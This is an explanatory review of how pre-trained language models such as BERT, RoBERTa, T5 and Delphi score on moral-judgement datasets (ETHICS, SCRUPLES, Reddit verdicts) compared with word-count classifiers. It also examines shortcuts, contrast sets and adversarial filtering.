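Several studies have looked for moral information in language models before any training on moral labels. Jentzsch, Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting (2019), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like moral choices*, used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They encoded a question such as "Should I kill people?" and two possible answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". If e stands for the encoder's output, the score of an action is

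score = cos(e(question), e(yes)) − cos(e(question), e(no))

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means that the question lies closer to "yes". Their follow-up, *The moral choice machine* (2020), averaged the score over several wordings and added context to the verbs. The encoder gave killing people a worse score than killing time, which a fixed vector for "kill" could not do by itself. The scores also changed when the researchers trained the encoder on books and news from different periods, or on religious and constitutional texts. This suggests that the scores reflect the attitudes in the training text.

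In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on human-like moral biases in language models, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the two answers with a single direction. They encoded sentences about actions that people clearly approve or disapprove of, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the encodings varied most. If m is this direction and e(s) is the encoding of a new sentence s, the sentence's score is m · e(s). Approved and disapproved actions tended to lie towards opposite ends, and the scores of further phrases followed human ratings fairly well.

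This score is a weighted sum, like the one in logistic regression on averaged word vectors, but e(s) already reflects how the words combine, so a simple final rule can capture more. The principal component analysis also used no moral labels, although the researchers chose the actions it was applied to. Because they chose clear examples at both extremes, the direction might partly measure how pleasant an action sounds. Comparing taking out the rubbish, which is unpleasant but fine, with accepting a bribe, which is pleasant but wrong, would help separate pleasantness from morality.

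The encoders in both lines of work also had some additional training on labelled pairs of sentences, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, so these results don't reflect pre-training alone. That training contained no moral verdicts, but it may have made distinctions like "should" and "should not" easier to find. Even when information can be found in a model's internal numbers, the model may not use it when asked for a verdict. In the Delphi study, GPT-3 without any solved examples matched fewer two-class labels for actions than a program that always gave the most common answer.

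### What the moral judgements add

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of the later rounds of training by fine-tuning T5-11B, UNICORN and Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five parts of ETHICS. The three models have the same architecture and size, so any difference comes from their earlier training. Delphi did best on all five parts, with relative improvements over the other models ranging from 2.5% to 100.9%.

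A relative improvement of 100.9% means that Delphi's score was slightly more than double the score it was compared with. Since no score can exceed 100%, the lower one must have been below 50%, which is worse than guessing on a test with two equally common answers. The largest improvement therefore almost certainly comes from a part of ETHICS that is scored by groups, as the justice questions are. Group scoring exaggerates differences. If a model's accuracy on single, independent verdicts rose from 70% to 83%, its score on groups of four would roughly double, from 24% to 47%.

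The commonsense morality test is weaker evidence of transfer than the others because the Norm Bank includes the short scenarios from that part of ETHICS. It does not include the long scenarios or the other four parts, which cover justice, duties, character traits and the pleasantness of events. An advantage on the excluded material means that Delphi applied what it learned from the Norm Bank to different kinds of questions.

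Some of this advantage could come from practice at giving short verdicts rather than from learning about morality. The comparison with UNICORN partly tests this, because UNICORN had also been trained on a large set of questions and Delphi still beat it. But UNICORN's training mostly involved choosing the likelier of several options, while Delphi had trained on more than a million examples of judging whether something was good or bad. A better control would be a model trained on as many non-moral verdicts, such as whether products or films are good.

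The preprint makes a similar comparison for hate speech, with the scores written out. One dataset, DynaHate, has four rounds. In the first, people wrote posts intended to fool an existing classifier. In later rounds, they altered those posts, adapted real ones and wrote about particular target groups. Jiang and colleagues trained each model on 100 posts from the first round only, or on 100 from every round, and tested it on the later rounds. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes. For the hateful class, F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are really hateful with the share of hateful posts that get flagged.

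| Training examples | T5-11B | UNICORN | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the first round | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 100 from each of the four rounds | 76.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 |

Delphi's advantage is largest when the test posts differ most from the training posts. On new posts from the first round, models trained only on that round all scored between 86 and 87, with Delphi slightly behind. The moral judgements seem to have helped Delphi generalise from a few examples, but to have done little when the examples already matched the test. However, the Norm Bank also includes thousands of posts labelled for offensiveness, which the other two models hadn't trained on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those posts from the effect of everyday moral judgements.

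### What the common-sense questions add

UNICORN's training made almost no difference to Delphi's final accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a second version directly from T5-11B, without the common-sense questions, and a third from T5-large, which has only about 770 million parameters. The table shows how often each version matched the labels in the validation set.

| Starting model | Actions, three classes | Actions, two classes | Yes/no statements |
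|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN (Delphi) | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| T5-11B | 80.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| T5-large | 80.0% | 91.5% | 97.4% |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |

With the common-sense questions, the score is 0.2 percentage points higher in one column and unchanged in the others. That is about 200 of the 99,874 actions, and many of those are different versions of the same item. Jiang and colleagues call the improvement minor, but it may not be a real improvement, since repeating the training with the examples in a different order could plausibly change the score by as much.

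Common sense may still be relevant to moral verdicts. T5-11B had probably absorbed much of it from web text, and more than a million judged examples could supply some of the rest. For example, the verdict that mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous conveys a physical fact along with a norm. If so, the extra round of common-sense training should matter more when there are few labelled examples. The hate speech results only partly support this. UNICORN beat T5-11B by 6.2 points after training on the first round of data alone, but was slightly behind after training on all four rounds. It was also slightly behind on another hate speech dataset, despite having only 100 training examples.

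### How much data, and which examples

The larger starting model brought a more noticeable gain. Replacing T5-large with T5-11B, which has roughly 14 times as many parameters, raised two-class accuracy for actions from 91.5% to 93.3%, removing about a fifth of the errors. In the three-class test, where most errors come from the unclear boundary between good and permissible actions, accuracy rose only 0.4 points.

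Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of moral training data. With 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, accuracy was already 86.9%. A crowdworking project could collect more examples than that in a few days. With all the examples, accuracy was 93.2%, so a thousandfold increase in data cut the error rate roughly in half.

This early rise is the best evidence in the Delphi study for what pre-training contributes. The 1,400 short texts probably could not teach a network the meanings of most words in the test set, or how they combine. The examples more likely taught it to use distinctions that its parameters already captured. Jiang and colleagues did not include a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same examples, which would have made this argument much stronger by showing how much of the 86.9% comes from obvious vocabulary.

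It is also not certain which model produced these figures. According to the preprint, the researchers used T5-large to study the effect of the amount of training data. But the 93.2% in the journal article is higher than the preprint's two-class score for T5-large on actions, even though both use the full training set. The researchers may have repeated the runs or scored them differently. The overall pattern of a fast rise followed by slow improvement holds either way, but small differences between these figures and those in the table above mean little.

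The kind of training example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues compared simple descriptions, such as "speaking", with compound ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". They counted a description as simple if it had none of the words that usually introduce context, such as "after", "but" and "while". About 7% of the training examples were simple by this test. A model trained on all of them reached 87.1%, while one trained on a random 1% of the whole training set, which mixed simple and compound descriptions, reached 89.7%.

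The model did better with the mixed set, which had about 14,000 examples, than with the simple set, which had about 97,000. Even with only 1,400 mixed examples, it came within 0.2 points of its result with 97,000 simple ones. Evidently, a model learns little about how context changes a verdict from judgements of isolated actions, and needs some examples that include context.

But the test set also consists mostly of compound descriptions, if it resembles the training set in composition. A model trained on simple descriptions is therefore tested mostly on a kind of description it has not seen, while the mixed examples match the test closely. Any classifier, even one that only counts words, should do better with matching data, because the simple descriptions contain none of the connecting words and fewer of the words that follow them. Testing whether the model had learned a general way to combine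 an action with its context would have required holding back certain combinations, for example by including "speaking loudly" and "in a library" in training but never together.

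## How much better do pre-trained models do on the same data?

The Delphi study did not test a classical classifier on the Norm Bank, so we cannot tell from Delphi's accuracy how much pre-training improves on counting words. Other researchers have trained language models and classical classifiers on the same labels. The language models were far ahead on short, clear-cut questions, but their advantage was much smaller on long stories about real conflicts, where a naive Bayes classifier scored slightly above BERT by one measure. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far smaller than today's chat assistants.

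### Clear-cut cases

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a simple program and four pre-trained transformers on the same examples from ETHICS. The simple program uses averaged word vectors from GloVe, a widely used set. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but was pre-trained on roughly ten times as much text. ALBERT-xxlarge is a variant of BERT that needs less memory. The table gives the scores of all five, in percent, on the ordinary test set.

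| Program | Commonsense | Pleasantness | Justice | Duties | Traits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 24.2 |
| Averaged word vectors | 62.9 | 67.9 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 73.4 | 26.0 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 51.6 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 74.6 | 32.7 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 56.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 60.3 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
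| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 81.9 | 59.9 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 71.0 |

The commonsense column is the closest to everyday moral judgment. Averaged word vectors got 37.1% of these scenarios wrong, while BERT-base, the smallest language model, got 13.5% wrong, which is nearly two-thirds fewer errors. The test had 3,885 scenarios, so this difference is too large to be due to chance.

The scores for justice, duties and traits look much worse because Hendrycks and colleagues grouped the questions in these tasks and gave credit only when every answer in a group was correct. For justice and duties, each group has four questions. If the four answers were independent, a program that answers each question correctly with probability p would get a whole group right with probability p⁴, so the fourth root of its score estimates p. On that assumption, averaged vectors answered about 57% of single justice questions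 correctly, BERT-base 71% and RoBERTa-large 87%. For duties the figures are 65%, 79% and 88%. Errors within a group are probably correlated, so these figures are approximate, but they put the gap in the same range as the one for commonsense morality.

The averages in the last column mix the two ways of counting, so RoBERTa-large's 68.0% doesn't mean it was right twice as often as averaged vectors, which scored 33.5%. Random guessing would average 24.2%.

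In the traits task, a program reads a scenario and a trait and decides whether the trait fits. Each scenario comes with five traits, of which one fits. The chance level of 8.2% equals 0.2 × 0.8⁴, which is how often a program gets all five right if it says "fits" at random one time in five. Averaged vectors scored 8.5%, and the algebra of weighted sums explains why they hardly beat guessing. For a scenario s and a trait t with n words in total, the score is

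z = b + (1/n) [Σ u · v(word in s) + u · v(t)]

Changing the trait changes only the last term, which does not depend on the scenario. The program therefore ranks any five one-word traits in the same order for every scenario. For example, in two scenarios a clerk gives a woman too much change. She returns it at once in the first and knowingly leaves with it in the second. If the program ranks "honest" above "dishonest" in the first scenario, it also does so in the second. A transformer can match the trait to the action, and BERT-base got 33.1% of the groups right.

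The gap is smallest for pleasantness, where BERT-base beat averaged vectors by 5.5 points. On this task, every program scored each event by itself and didn't have to match one text with another. Words such as "cancer" probably also reveal a good deal about how pleasant an event was.

A later model did much better on two of the tasks. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a transformer from 2021. It scored 78.0% on duties and 76.3% on traits. By the same fourth-root estimate, about 94% of its individual answers about duties were right. On pleasantness it scored 81.6%, no better than ALBERT three years earlier.

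They then applied the three fine-tuned models to the short commonsense scenarios. None of the models had been fine-tuned on commonsense verdicts, although the researchers used 1,000 of those labels to set a cutoff for the pleasantness model. Each model alone matched 71.5% to 77.1% of the labels, and the three combined matched 82.3%. Averaged word vectors trained on commonsense verdicts reached 62.9%. The comparison is loose because the 62.9% also covers the long forum posts, but it suggests that what a fine-tuned transformer learns from one kind of moral question partly carries over to another.

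Pre-trained models give mixed results when fine-tuned on few labelled examples. Takeshita and colleagues repeat scores from the Delphi study for T5-11B after fine-tuning on 100 examples per task. On pleasantness it scored 82.8%, above every model in the table, though those models had trained on the full set. On duties it scored 16.9%, slightly below averaged word vectors trained on about 18,000 examples. On traits it scored 1.6%, worse than guessing. A program that answers "does not fit" almost every time would produce such a score, because it would judge about four traits in five correctly but get hardly any whole group right. Evidently, T5 could already distinguish pleasant events from unpleasant ones, but 100 examples were too few to teach it the other two tasks.

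### Paired actions and whole anecdotes

Lourie and colleagues tested much the same programs on both parts of SCRUPLES, so their results can be compared between short and long texts. They report macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 score over the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. For the paired actions, where a program picks the less ethical of two, the scores were as follows.

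| Program | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0.341 | 0.342 |
| Random guessing | 0.499 | 0.505 |
| Length of the descriptions | 0.511 | 0.483 |
| Style features | 0.550 | 0.524 |
| Logistic regression on words and pairs | 0.650 | 0.643 |
| BERT | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| BERT, trained on all votes | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa | 0.757 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all votes | 0.760 | 0.783 |
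| People | 0.807 | 0.804 |
| Estimated maximum | 0.848 | 0.846 |

The rows marked "trained on all votes" show versions that learned from the number of votes for each answer instead of only the majority's choice. The estimated maximum is below 1 because people disagree about some pairs.

On the test set, logistic regression closes about 46% of the gap between random guessing and human performance, while BERT closes 72% and RoBERTa 81%. With all the votes, RoBERTa closes 93%. So individual words and short phrases carry a good part of the information in these pairs, and pre-trained models recover much of the rest.

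For the anecdotes, a program has to choose among five answers about who was at fault. The last column of the next table gives cross-entropy (lower is better), which is the average of −log p over people's votes, where p is the probability the program gave to the answer each person chose.

| Program | F1, development | F1, test | Cross-entropy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.164 | 0.161 | 1.609 |
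| Random guessing | 0.197 | 0.191 | none |
| Style features | 0.165 | 0.162 | 1.609 |
| Random forest | 0.164 | 0.161 | 1.609 |
| Naive Bayes, word presence | 0.168 | 0.168 | 1.609 |
| Naive Bayes, word counts | 0.202 | 0.192 | 1.609 |
| Naive Bayes, complement version | 0.234 | 0.229 | 1.609 |
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 0.192 | 1.609 |
| BERT | 0.218 | 0.216 | 1.086 |
| BERT, trained on all votes | 0.232 | 0.259 | 1.063 |
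| RoBERTa | 0.278 | 0.305 | 1.046 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all votes | 0.296 | 0.302 | 1.030 |
| People | 0.468 | 0.490 | none |
| Estimated best | 0.682 | 0.707 | 0.742 |

The best simple classifier, complement naive Bayes, had a higher F1 score on the test set than ordinary BERT (0.229 against 0.216). It estimates the weights for each answer from all the texts that received a different answer, which helps with rare answers because there is more text to estimate their weights from. The other simple classifiers learned almost nothing. The random forest's scores equal those from always answering that the other party is to blame, so it probably gave that answer every time.

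Macro F1 is a harsh measure for this task because it gives all five answers equal weight. People chose "everybody", "nobody" or "not enough information" in fewer than one vote in six, yet these answers make up three-fifths of the score. A program that never used them could not exceed 0.4, even if it was right every time the blame lay with only the author or only the other party. BERT may therefore have some ability to tell those two cases apart despite its low score.

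The language models' advantage in cross-entropy is smaller than it seems. The simple classifiers all scored 1.609, the natural logarithm of 5, which is the score for giving each of the five answers a 20% chance. They got this score because Lourie and colleagues rescaled every program's probabilities before scoring, which turned any that were worse than an even split into an even split. A program that ignored the text and gave each answer its overall share of the votes, such as 54.4% for blaming the other party, would score about 1.13, based on the shares in the development set. BERT's 1.086 is only slightly better, and RoBERTa's best result, 1.030, covers about a quarter of the distance from 1.13 to the estimated best score of 0.742.

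Lourie and colleagues conclude that the anecdotes may be hard mainly because the narratives are complex, since the same models do well on simple actions. This is plausible because an average anecdote has about 410 tokens and BERT accepts at most 512, so its input limit would cut off the end of many longer ones. But the tasks differ in more than length. An anecdote describes a single conflict in which each side may have a point, whereas choosing the worse of two unrelated actions, such as lying and cooking badly, is often easy because one is trivial.

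### The same classifier with different inputs

Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it is hard to tell why a score improves. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by not changing BERT's parameters. In the experiment comparing main verbs with averaged word vectors, they also gave the same four classifiers a contextual representation of each description from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four classifiers.

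| Collection | Chance | Averaged word vectors | Main verb's vector | Contextual representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 descriptions | 10% | 12.7% | 30.3% | 48.2% |
| 132 descriptions | 20% | 29.3% | 45.7% | 57.7% |
| 69 descriptions | 20% | 34.8% | 41.7% | 44.6% |

Xie and colleagues give the chance level as 10% for every collection, but this is correct only for the largest, which has ten categories (a good and a bad version of each of five traits). The two smaller collections have five categories each, so their chance level is 20%.

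Even 20% is too low a baseline, because the categories differ in size. On the collection of 69, several combinations of input and classifier scored exactly 37.95%, probably because they picked the largest category every time. Similarly repeated scores on the collection of 132 suggest that its largest category holds about 32% of the descriptions. Averaged word vectors did no better than always picking the largest category on either collection. The contextual representation's lead on the collection of 69 amounts to four or five descriptions, and with one of the four classifiers the main verb alone did better.

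The result for the 500 descriptions is much firmer. The contextual representation scored at least 44.8% with every classifier, while averaged vectors never exceeded 16.8%. Each classifier trained on only about 400 descriptions at a time, so most of its information about sentence meaning must have come from the pre-trained encoder. The categories are traits such as honesty and loyalty, though, so a correct answer requires more than telling good from bad. Some mistakes made with the encoder also look like word matching. Logistic regression using its output labeled holding back snide comments about a team member "unfriendly" and not offering service to someone because of their clothes "charitable".

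With far more labels, word counts can beat contextual representations that have not been fine-tuned. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) collected 1.26 million comments from the same forum as the SCRUPLES anecdotes. They trained classifiers to predict whether a comment blamed or cleared the post's author. About 64% of the comments cleared the author, so always predicting that outcome would be about 64% accurate. Naive Bayes on word counts reached 72.1% accuracy, logistic regression on averaged BERT representations reached 70.1%, and fine-tuned BERT reached 89.0%.

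Two differences probably explain why BERT's representations did so well for Xie and colleagues and so poorly here. Naive Bayes had over a million comments to learn from, enough to estimate reliable weights for thousands of words. Botzer and colleagues also averaged BERT's representations of separate words, whereas Sentence-BERT had extra training to make its output useful for whole sentences.

This task is also easier than the ones above because the program only has to recognise a verdict that someone else has already given, as in the comment "you were rude to her". Botzer and colleagues state that their classifier judges the comment, not the poster's conduct. Some information may also have leaked from the training data into the test data. The comments come from only 7,500 posts, about 168 for each, and the researchers tested on each fifth of the data in turn. If they divided the comments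 at random, nearly every test comment had others from the same post in the training set. A program can learn from particular words how people voted on a recurring kind of post. For instance, the names of Ivy League universities were associated with clearing the poster, because many posters asked whether they were wrong to attend one. All four programs could benefit from this, so it affects how high the scores are more than how the programs rank.

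### Verdicts on Reddit posts

Predicting the verdict from the post itself is closer to moral judgement. In *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) fine-tuned several transformers to do this and reported up to 88% accuracy. They included no classical classifier, and the 88% probably reflects how they built the dataset.

Alhassan and colleagues collected about 110,000 usable posts and sorted them by whether the forum found the author at fault. It did not in 78% of the posts. When trained and tested on this natural mixture, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Longformer (a transformer that can read longer texts) all reached 78% accuracy, the same as a program that always predicts "not at fault". ALBERT and Longformer did make that prediction for every post. No model scored above 0.10 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated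 to the forum's verdicts.

They then made two smaller collections with 24,000 posts of each kind, so that guessing would score 50%. The models scored 77% to 81% on one collection and 87% to 88% on the other, which had longer posts. Alhassan and colleagues found the second result counterintuitive and suggested that long posts contain more regular patterns.

A simpler explanation is the length of the posts. The dataset has only 24,105 posts whose author was blamed, so both collections must contain nearly all of them, whatever their length. The researchers could therefore select by length only among posts whose author was cleared. They describe the second collection as posts of more than 512 words, but only about a quarter of all posts are that long. So most of its posts with a blamed author must be shorter than that, while those with a cleared author are long.

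If blamed authors write posts of typical length, a program that blames the author of every post with up to 512 words and clears everyone else will identify about 75% of blamed authors and never blame a cleared one. Its accuracy will be (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%, and its Matthews coefficient will be 0.75 / √(0.75 × 1.25), or about 0.77. Both figures nearly match the best reported results. Longformer also made similar errors in one run, identifying 4,495 of 6,019 blamed authors (74.7%) and wrongly blaming only 42 of 6,027 others. RoBERTa reads only the first 512 tokens, but it could still detect the difference in length, since a short post leaves part of its input empty.

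This explanation is an inference from the published counts. A test on posts matched for length would show whether it is correct. Until then, the result on the natural mixture, where the models learned almost nothing, is more informative.

In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh compared a transformer with a simpler method on posts from this forum. They selected 32,696 posts on which the most common vote agreed with the official verdict, and kept only those that blamed either the author or the other party. Logistic regression with features they designed reached a macro F1 of 0.65 on the test set. The same classifier with BERT representations reached 0.72, and random guessing scored 0.50. A program that used only sentence length scored 0.38, about the same as blaming the other party every time. They applied the same selection rules to posts with either verdict, and in their collection length seems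 to be a weak predictor of who was at fault.

BERT's 0.07 advantage in F1 is doubtful. For the same test, Xi and Singh report a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.69, averaged over the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which cannot exceed their ordinary mean, so the averaged F1 could be at most 0.67. If the reported precision and recall are right, the real gap is 0.02 or less.

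Their features supply some of what word counts lack. Some record how often the author acts and how often the author is acted upon, and others measure the emotional tone of the words attached to each person. When Xi and Singh removed these features and kept word counts, topics and general measures of style, F1 fell to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. That fits the failure of most simple classifiers on the SCRUPLES anecdotes. The 0.65 is only partly a classical result, because they used a BERT-based program to work out who did what to whom, and logistic regression only to combine the resulting features.

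### Detecting moral themes

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Mformer, to detect moral themes instead of predicting verdicts. The themes were the five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, and the texts were news and online discussions. Mformer's AUC was 4% to 12% better than that of existing methods on the kinds of text it was trained on, and up to 17% better on four other datasets. AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random text with the theme than to a random text without it.

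Such models have difficulty with new kinds of text. *MoralBERT* (2024) describes another model for detecting moral foundations, and a training method that discourages it from relying on features peculiar to one source. This method gave better predictions on unfamiliar sources than pooling all the training data. Like moral word lists, these models identify moral themes but don't judge who was in the wrong. A post about betrayal has loyalty as its theme whether its author was the traitor or the victim.

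### What else differs between the programs

Pre-training is one of several differences between the language models and the simple programs. On ETHICS, the baseline adjusts about a hundred weights on top of an average that ignores word order. BERT-base adjusts 110 million parameters, uses word order, and can represent combinations such as "helping" with "thief". Any of these differences could in principle produce the 24-point gap on commonsense morality.

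The amount of general text does not explain the difference, since BERT learned from less text than the word vectors did. Hendrycks and colleagues report 3 billion tokens for BERT and 840 billion for the vectors, but the second figure may be too high. They describe their vectors as having 100 numbers per word, while the public GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens have 300. GloVe's standard 100-number vectors come from about 6 billion tokens, which is still more than BERT had.

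Comparisons within the BERT family separate the effects of model size and pre-training text fairly well. BERT-base and BERT-large were pre-trained on the same text, and tripling the number of parameters raised the five-task average by 4.5 points, from 51.6% to 56.1%. RoBERTa-large keeps BERT-large's design but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text, and its average was another 11.9 points higher. Both models were then trained on the same moral labels, so this improvement must come from pre-training. The extra text may not explain all of it, because RoBERTa's developers also improved the training procedure, as Alhassan and colleagues note.

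Most of that improvement is in justice, duties and traits. On commonsense morality, tripling the model's size added 2.0 points and better pre-training added 1.9, each far less than the 23.6 points gained by going from averaged vectors to BERT-base. That step also changes more things at once than the other two.

A transformer with BERT's design but random starting parameters would help to separate the effect of pre-training from that of the design. Trained only on the moral labels, it could use word order and combinations of words but would have learned nothing from general text. If it scored close to 63% on commonsense morality, pre-training would be responsible for nearly all of BERT's lead, whereas a score close to 86% would mean the design was responsible. Neither the ETHICS nor the SCRUPLES experiments include this control. Another control, a network that reads fixed word vectors in order,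 would show how much accuracy an averaging program loses by ignoring word order.

Some indirect evidence suggests that pre-training helps. It seems unlikely that a network with random starting parameters could learn from 100 examples to rank events by pleasantness as well as T5 did, or reach Delphi's 86.9% from about 1,400 judgements. Xie and colleagues' result on 500 descriptions also supports pre-training, because their classifiers saw few labels and BERT's parameters stayed fixed. The result on Reddit comments is weaker evidence, because BERT gained 19 points there from fine-tuning on a million examples, and a transformer with random starting parameters might have learned much of the same thing.

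The choice of test examples also favours the language models on ETHICS. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the data, moved the examples on which these models did worst to a separate hard test, and drew the ordinary test from the rest. The ordinary test therefore leaves out many examples that models similar to BERT get wrong. A rough correction is to weight the scores on the two tests by the proportions of ordinary and hard examples in the whole collection, which reduces the gap between averaged vectors and BERT-base on commonsense morality from about 24 points to about 20.

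The researchers also tuned the transformers more than the word-vector program. They tried up to eight combinations of settings for each transformer, compared them on the test set itself, and reported the best run, but they trained the word-vector program with a default learning rate. With nearly 4,000 test scenarios, the best of eight similar runs would typically beat the average by about a point, which is too little to matter here. In SCRUPLES, the simple classifiers had the longer search for good settings, with 128 rounds against 32 for the language models, and logistic regression still finished well behind BERT on the paired actions.

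## Do the models track what matters morally or the wording?

A language model can match most human verdicts by relying on a shortcut, a cue that tends to accompany a verdict in a particular dataset but gives no reason for it. The gains on ETHICS and SCRUPLES could come from such shortcuts or from using the features of an action that people approve or disapprove of. To find out which, researchers need texts in which the shortcut leads to the wrong verdict.

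### How a shortcut earns a high score

Suppose the crowdworkers who write the scenarios usually name the victim of a wrong action ("I took Ruth's phone") but rarely name anyone in a harmless one. If names occur in 85% of the wrong actions and 15% of the harmless ones, a program that labels an action wrong whenever a name appears will be 85% accurate. A held-out test set won't reveal the problem if the same people wrote it, because names will predict the verdict there too.

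Training doesn't discourage the shortcut either. The penalty depends only on the probability the program gives to the human verdict. If the name and the harm point to the same verdict in most training examples, a program can reduce the penalty by using the name, which is easier to detect than the harm.

Shortcuts and moral features aren't always easy to tell apart. Stealing is usually wrong, so "stole" is a good reason to expect a negative verdict. The word is a shortcut only if the model also labels "I stole a glance at the clock" as wrong.

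### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of nearly identical texts whose small differences change the correct label. In one pair from ETHICS, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator. Eric holds the door with his foot in one version and presses the button to close it in the other. The trait "polite" fits only the first.

To build such pairs, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write scenarios with different labels at the same time and keep them similar. For several tasks they required a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A program that relies only on what the two versions share, such as the topic or a name, gives both the same answer and so gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on single texts and 0% when both answers must be right, while random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

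Contrast sets don't remove shortcuts from the words that differ between versions. In the pair about a woman who gets too much change, she "knowingly" leaves in one version and "instantly" returns the money in the other. If workers often wrote "knowingly" in scenarios about dishonest people, a program could learn to pick "dishonest" from that word alone.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Adversarial filtering doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcuts are. It uses trained models to find the examples that shortcuts don't solve. Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS Hard Test this way:

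1. They split the candidate examples at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. They trained two small models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, on the larger part and recorded each model's penalty on every test example.
3. They repeated this five times with different splits, to get penalties for all the candidates.
4. They averaged the two models' penalties for each example and ranked the examples.
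5. The examples with the highest penalties became the Hard Test, and the ordinary test came from the rest.

The penalty on an example is about 0.1 if a model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the probability is 10%. The highest-ranked examples are therefore those on which the small models were confidently wrong.

The table shows Hard Test scores in percent. The second column of figures is the drop from the ordinary commonsense test, in percentage points.

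| Program | Commonsense | Drop | Pleasantness | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 |
| Averaged word vectors | 44.0 | 18.9 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| BERT-base | 48.7 | 37.8 | 44.9 | 24.0 |
| BERT-large | 51.1 | 37.4 | 49.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 63.4 | 27.0 | 62.9 | 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.0 | 26.1 | 67.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 66.0 | 7.3 | 64.8 | 32.3 |

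On commonsense morality, BERT-base's lead over averaged word vectors shrinks from 23.6 points to 4.7, and BERT-base does no better than chance. RoBERTa-large keeps much more of its lead, which falls from 27.5 points to 19.4.

A trained program can do worse than a coin flip if it follows a cue that is wrong for most of the test questions. A coin flip is right about half the time on any set of questions with two answers, however the set was chosen. Suppose a cue gives the right verdict for 85 scenarios out of 100, and filtering keeps 20 scenarios, including 12 of the 15 for which the cue gives the wrong verdict. A program that follows the cue then gets only 8 of the 20 right, or 40%.

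Averaged word vectors were not used in the filtering, yet they scored 44.0% on the Hard Test's 3,964 scenarios, which is too far below 50% to be due to chance. So some of what misled the small transformers can probably be detected from individual words, which suggests that those transformers relied partly on vocabulary. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a model that judges a mislabelled scenario sensibly gets a high penalty, and the filter moves high-penalty scenarios to the Hard Test. Other workers had already checked all the examples once, but the researchers describe a further check only for the ordinary test.

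The filter also makes the comparison unfair to BERT-base. It used DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT-base, so the Hard Test is full of examples that BERT-base in particular was likely to get wrong. A filter built from averaged word vectors would probably have lowered the word vectors' score more. BERT-base's 4.7-point lead on the Hard Test is therefore no better an estimate of its general advantage than its 23.6-point lead on the ordinary test. The earlier estimate of about 20 points, which combines the two tests, is fairer.

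Comparing BERT-large with RoBERTa-large is more informative because they have the same design and the filter used a smaller version of each. RoBERTa's better pre-training added 1.9 points on the ordinary commonsense test but 12.3 on the Hard Test. Better pre-training seems to help most on examples where the easy cues fail, and an ordinary test contains too few of those to show this.

GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, had the highest commonsense score on the Hard Test, although it trailed all the fine-tuned models on the ordinary test. The researchers did not fine-tune it. They put 32 solved examples in the prompt for short scenarios and eight for long ones, so it had little chance to learn cues peculiar to ETHICS. This may be why its score fell so little on the Hard Test. Its mistakes may also have had less in common with those of the two small models used to select that test's examples.

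### Strange verdicts and scores

Individual errors give a better idea of what a model responds to. Hendrycks and colleagues found that BERT-base gave "I kicked my dog" a 99.7% probability of being clearly wrong. For "I advised her to get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool", the probability was only 37%. It rose to 63% when they changed "advised" to "commanded".

Commanding someone is arguably worse than advising them, so a rise makes sense, but both actions are plainly wrong and the model judged one of them acceptable. The effect of changing a name is harder to justify. The probability was 55% with "advised Lauren" in place of "advised her" and 46% with "advised Ruth", so swapping one name for the other reversed the verdict. Because the researchers picked these sentences to illustrate errors, the examples don't show how often a name makes a difference.

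RoBERTa-large's scores in the pleasantness task have similar problems. The function σ from the training penalty turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first event is more pleasant.

| First event | Score | Second event | Score | Probability that the first is more pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My cup is half full | 0.2 | My cup is half empty | −1.7 | 87% |
| I won $100,000 | 15.2 | I won $101,000 | 14.9 | 57% |
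| I won $100,000 | 15.2 | I won $101,101 | 11.5 | 98% |
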